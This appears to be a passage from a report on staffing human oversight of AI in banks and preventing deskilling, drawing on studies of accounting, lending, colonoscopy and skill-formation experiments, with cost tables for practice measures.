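**Hiring someone with both skills** is attractive but expensive. The US website Tech Jacks Solutions puts the pay of AI risk managers at $120,000 to $180,000, citing a salary survey by the privacy association IAPP, though this is a weak guide to pay elsewhere. A person with that title may know risk management well but very little about lending, so the bank should give candidates both the loan-record test and the agent test before it pays a premium. If the recruit leaves, the bank loses both skills at once.

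**Rotation** takes longer but teaches more. A payments specialist who has spent six months with the engineers knows which requests are easy and whom to call when something breaks at night. Managers tend to resist it because each loses a productive employee and gets a beginner.

**Pairing** a banking expert with an IT specialist is the quickest way to fill the gap, since neither has to learn the other's job first. It should be the first remedy for the most important systems. Someone independent still needs to check the pair's work, and the arrangement can fail if one partner changes jobs.

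**Outside help** suits work that a bank needs only occasionally, such as the first simulated attack on a new AI agent. The bank's own validator should run the tests under the consultant's direction, and the contract should let the bank keep the test scripts, so that it doesn't have to buy the same 20 days of consulting again next year.

There is limited evidence that these measures work. The surveys cover courses and job titles, not the errors people catch afterwards. In the Cambridge survey, 23% of firms that reported higher profits from AI called their workforce highly prepared, compared with 6% of firms whose profits had not changed. But profitable firms can also afford more training, and an optimistic manager may have given favourable answers to both questions. In the fieldwork on hiring software, developers and human-resources staff kept learning from each other, which gives some support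 to pairing and rotation, but the study did not compare them with a classroom course.

A bank can get better evidence by testing its own experts with planted errors. It could train six of the 12 experts this quarter and the other six next quarter, then compare how many errors each group catches before and after the first course. With 25 errors per expert, each group would face 150 in each test. If only the trained group clearly improves, the course probably helped, though with six people per group, one unusually good reviewer could account for part of the difference.

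### Whether reviewers need more banking knowledge or less

*Banking has an AI blind spot* (Thomas, 2026) argues that banks are rushing to adopt AI while often playing down basic banking education for new employees, executives and boards, and warns that this will end in disaster.

The tests above give this argument some support. Spotting the haulier's problem requires understanding profit margins, and spotting the refinanced loan requires understanding how borrowers get into trouble. If a bank spends its whole training budget on teaching employees to write instructions for an AI, they will get fluent answers but won't be able to tell which are wrong.

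However, there is a good case that a bank could manage with a few experts and many generalists who use AI to help them review. A current AI model can explain merchant credit to a beginner, list the questions an experienced underwriter would ask and check a file against all of them. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, even a much older model led research and commercial staff to propose equally technical ideas. Automated controls can also take over some of the checking. Deloitte argues that banks should direct human judgement to the points of greatest risk instead of having people review every output.

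The two views are partly about different kinds of knowledge. AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, but it helps much less with knowledge that exists only inside one bank, such as when the bank stops counting days in arrears or which branches refinance struggling customers.

Reviewers tend to help only where they are more accurate than the AI, so a reviewer with basic knowledge will have less to add as the AI gets better. The bank may need fewer reviewers, but they will need to know more. Keeping the same number of reviewers and training each of them less would therefore be a mistake.

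A bank can test whether each AI system makes up for a lack of experience. It could ask experienced loan officers without an AI assistant and new employees with one to find the same planted errors. If the new employees catch as many, including errors that depend on the bank's own rules, the bank can safely require less experience for that role. It should repeat the test when the AI or the work changes.

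### How many people a bank with 40 AI systems needs

A hypothetical mid-sized bank has 40 AI systems. It rates six as highly material, including its credit scoring and fraud models, 14 as medium and 20 as low. In data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 68% of firms with at least 50 employees had six or more dedicated AI staff. This is only a loose benchmark because it covers technical teams, not hours of oversight. The hours below are therefore assumptions, which the bank should replace with its own records after a few months.

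The estimate covers test cases, samples of outputs, validation, monitoring and audit in a normal year. It excludes the time to build the systems and decide referred cases. For each highly material system, banking experts spend 500 hours a year reading sampled outputs, or just over 200 outputs a month at 12 minutes each. They spend another 200 hours writing test cases, reviewing changes and meeting the IT team.

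| Who | Hours per high system | Hours per medium system | Hours per low system | Total hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking experts | 700 | 120 | 4 | 5,960 | 4.5 |
| IT team | 300 | 80 | 10 | 3,120 | 2.4 |
| Validators | 250 | 60 | 4 | 2,420 | 1.8 |
| Internal auditors | 50 | 10 | 2 | 480 | 0.4 |
| Everyone | 1,300 | 270 | 20 | 11,980 | 9.1 |

A full-time employee works 220 days of 7.5 hours, or 1,650 hours a year. If training, leave cover and general meetings take a fifth of that, 1,320 hours remain for oversight. At that rate, 11,980 hours of oversight require about nine full-time staff, who cost about £820,000 a year at the salaries used above.

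The six highly material systems take 65% of the hours, so the estimate depends heavily on the ratings. If the second line decides that four of the medium systems are highly material, the bank needs another 4,120 hours, or three more people. A higher volume of output also takes more hours to check. The credit-memo model in the earlier example needs 100 hours of sampling a month, or 1,200 a year instead of 500, which adds about half a person's work. The first year will also take longer because nobody has written the test cases yet.

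The 12 part-time banking experts could fill the first row. At two days a week each, they provide the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff, slightly more than the 4.5 required. The bank should not hire four or five full-time experts instead, because they would soon lose touch with customers, and so few people could hardly cover lending, payments, treasury, financial crime and regulatory reporting.

Their skills also have to match the systems. If nine of the 12 are lenders and only one understands treasury, the bank has enough hours in total but nobody to check the cash forecast when that person is ill. Bank Director found a similar weakness in cyberattack planning, where 36% of the banks that had rehearsed their response discovered that they relied too much on one individual or function. For each highly material system, the bank should name a second expert and have them run the review alone at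 least once a year.

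## How to keep banking expertise when AI does the routine work

A loan officer needs to have read the accounts of many ordinary farms to notice when a dairy farm has no merchant credit at the end of winter. Ordinary cases are also the easiest to automate, so AI tends to take over the work that trains people to check the AI's output.

Suppose ten loan officers share a bank's 300 farm applications a year, or 30 each. If a scoring model decides 80% of them automatically, each officer reads only six, all of them borderline. The officer then has little chance to learn what a normal farm looks like.

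Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that used to maintain it. An experienced loan officer who gets rusty can probably recover with practice, but a trainee who never learned to judge a loan has no skill to recover, and the bank may not notice the gap for years.

For example, a bank with 12 lending experts might lose two each year and need five years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring trainees today, its current trainees will replace the experts who leave over the next five years. By the end of the sixth year, it will have ten experts. If it then starts hiring trainees again, it will have only two experts by the end of the tenth year, and the first of the new trainees will qualify a year later. It could hire experts from other banks, unless those banks had also stopped training people.

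### An accounting firm that had to relearn its own work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with the firm's accountants and managers.

In 2008 the firm introduced software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. Accounting and tax rules treat these assets differently, so someone has to track the gap over many years. The software did this and produced a report that looked like the official tax form. It rarely made mistakes, and the accountants largely stopped checking it. When the tax agency asked questions, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested answers.

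In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that could not do this work. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants did not know the old software had been doing it for them. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier.

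An accountant who had long done the task now felt unsure how to do it. Two others had joined the department around the time the firm introduced the software and had never learned the details. The firm had safeguards. One accountant took outside courses and taught the rest, and the software could explain its calculations. But a colleague recalled not paying attention during the training, the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and the one who took the courses left soon after the firm dropped the software. To recover, the accountants studied old client records, attended compulsory courses and wrote manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

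The closest match in a bank is regulatory reporting, where staff are also responsible for figures that depend on detailed, changing rules. The case shows how a firm can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often this happens. The researchers relied on people's memories instead of testing their skills, and chose to study the problem because they had come across it at this firm.

### Loan consultants who no longer decided

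*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) draws on 2019 interviews with 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at a large German banking group, and 11 people at the company that supplied its AI. Since 2017 the system had decided on private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants entered the customer's data and passed on its decision, which they could not overrule.

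Many experienced consultants felt reduced to data entry, while front-desk employees could work as loan consultants after a short training course. One manager said it didn't really matter whether a consultant had any loan expertise. Strich and colleagues warn that errors in the system may go unnoticed because newcomers don't know enough to question its decisions.

Some experienced consultants used their knowledge to get around the system. They worked out that it turned down recent immigrants, so they changed a customer's recorded time in Germany from one year to two and got an approval. A bank that wants to keep such people should give them a legitimate way to challenge a refusal.

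This is the most direct evidence about lending, but it concerns how people saw their work. The researchers did not test whether veterans had become worse at judging loans or whether newcomers missed errors. The bank reported fewer defaults and higher profits on small loans after it introduced the system, so the loss of expertise had not yet done visible harm.

### Doctors working without their usual AI

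The best measurements come from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 to detect possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of patients.

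The true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, though the researchers adjusted for this. They did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

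A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly either.

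The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

Watching a live image for growths is more like scanning fraud alerts than working through a bakery's accounts, so a bank should not expect a drop of the same size. But the Polish doctors did worse even though they kept practising without AI, so setting aside some cases for people may not be enough to preserve their skills.

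### Whether people learn when AI helps them

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 software developers, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience. The developers wrote two short programs using a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

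Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults, the skill a reviewer of AI needs most.

How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who let it write all the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn in the first place.

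Larger experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked it to explain things.

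*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, also offers some encouraging evidence from real jobs. When the AI broke down, call-centre staff who had worked with it were still faster than they had been before they first used it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

A one-hour programming task is very different from five years of learning to lend, and GPT-4o is an old model. A current model can explain a set of accounts much better, but it also leaves the trainee less to do. Even so, the experiments suggest that a trainee who asks why a farm's debts look low will learn more than one who accepts the summary. Banks can influence whether trainees ask such questions, because they decide what the trainee's screen shows and when.

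### Job cuts and trainee places

Trainees can learn only if the bank hires them. Expansion Solutions, a business magazine, cites a 2025 forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence that banks worldwide will cut up to 200,000 jobs over five years because of AI. According to PwC, financial firms still advertised more jobs in 2025 than in 2024. But the total can rise while trainee places disappear, for example if a bank replaces ten junior analysts with 12 engineers. Each bank should therefore count how many trainees start in each function and how many cases they handle from start to finish.

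Banks can decide to cut jobs too early when they introduce AI. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the decision and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

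The dispute was about workload, not lost expertise. The bank could correct its mistake within weeks because the employees were still there and still knew the work, but a bank that discovers after five years that it needs its junior lenders can't simply reverse the decision.

### Which skills a bank can let go

People have lost many skills without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite handwriting and changing gears by hand, and point out that keeping an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that even at the accounting firm, the manager still considered the automated software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

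The manager may have been right. If the software saved 1,500 hours a year for seven years and relearning the work took 3,000 hours, the firm still saved 7,500 hours overall. This total doesn't account for the client who asked how it could trust the firm's figures again, or the penalty one accountant believed the firm had narrowly avoided.

A skill is worth keeping if the bank would need it before it could retrain staff or hire someone who has the skill. The bank may also need the skill every day to check the AI, unless a simple program or later results would catch the same errors in time.

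| Skill | Time to relearn | When the bank would need it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing figures from accounts into the lending system | A morning | The day the software fails | Let it go, but keep written instructions |
| Judging a small business from its accounts | Years | Every day, to check the AI | Keep it in several people |
| Repairing failed payments | Weeks | The day the agent fails | Keep enough people for urgent payments |
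| Putting loans in the right category for a regulatory return | Months | The next return | Keep it in at least two people |
| Drafting standard commentary for the return | Days | The next return | Let it go |

If a bank is unsure whether staff should keep practising a task by hand, it can compare the cost of the practice with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose two treasury employees each spend a day a month forecasting cash by hand, at a total cost of about £8,700 a year. Suppose also that a week without the forecasting system would cost £500,000 in emergency borrowing, which employees who could forecast by hand would prevent. The practice is then worthwhile if the chance of such a week is above about 1.7% a year. Nobody knows that chance exactly, but the treasurer and the IT team can probably agree whether it is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

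Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, they will require a bank that uses AI to score individuals to have competent people oversee it, even if keeping that expertise doesn't seem worth the cost.

### Five ways to keep a skill in use

The costs below are for a bank with 12 loan officers, who cost £45 an hour, and six trainees, who each earn £40,000 a year, or about £24 an hour.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Evidence |
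|---|---|---|
| Each officer decides two applications a week without AI | £36,000 | Mixed: the Polish doctors did worse despite unaided cases |
| Trainees decide before they see the AI's answer | £12,000 | Indirect, from experiments on learning |
| Each trainee spends three months in operations | £30,000 | No direct test in these studies |
| Staff work for two days a year with the system off | £4,000 | No direct test in these studies |
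| The bank tests and records who can do each critical task | £5,400 | No direct test, but good reasons to distrust AI-assisted results |

Together, the five measures cost about £87,000, slightly more than one banking expert's salary. The bank should start with the drills and the record, because they are cheap and show where it needs the other three.

**Cases without AI** should be chosen at random from the applications the model decides automatically, so that officers keep seeing ordinary borrowers. If each of the 12 officers reviews two a week, they will review 1,056 files a year, at 45 minutes each. The officer writes down a decision and a reason before comparing them with the model's. The comparison also checks automatic decisions that nobody else reads. Nobody knows how many unaided cases an officer needs, so the bank should use planted errors to check whether two a week is enough.

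**Deciding first**, before seeing the AI's answer, gives trainees practice on files they would handle anyway. If each trainee handles 1,000 files a year, five extra minutes per file add up to 500 hours a year for the six trainees. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that doctors should form their own view before consulting the AI, but says this still needs testing. A trainee in a hurry may type any guess to see the AI's answer, so a senior officer should mark a sample of the first answers. The trainee can then ask the AI to explain any difference between the two answers.

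**Rotation through operations** lets trainees see what happens after a loan is approved. In collections, for example, they talk to a café owner who has run out of money and learn which warning signs they should have noticed in the original accounts. Trainees should handle real cases themselves, because they will learn little by watching another automated system. The cost estimate is based on trainees working at half speed for three months.

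**Drills with the system off** test the whole team. On a drill day, loan officers decide by hand the 60 applications that the model would normally handle, which costs about £2,000. The most experienced officer should not take part, because the team could lose that person, just as the accounting firm lost its best-trained accountant. One of the German consultants predicted that newer colleagues would be helpless if something went beyond the steps the system laid out, and a drill would show whether that is true.

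One day is too short for regulatory reporting. Clients and the tax agency found the accounting firm's errors only when they looked at the balance sheets, months after the software was gone. The reporting team should instead rebuild an entire past return by hand and compare it with the one the bank filed.

**The record of skills** should list, for each critical task, who can do it, when they last did it without AI and how well. Testing three people on each of 20 tasks once a year, at two hours per test, takes 120 hours. Good work done with AI should not count as evidence of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people's results with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards. Without AI, those who had used it solved 3.42 items a minute and the others 3.86, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

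The head of each function should look at the record before agreeing to any job cuts. If only one person can still do a critical task, that person should train a colleague before anyone leaves the team.
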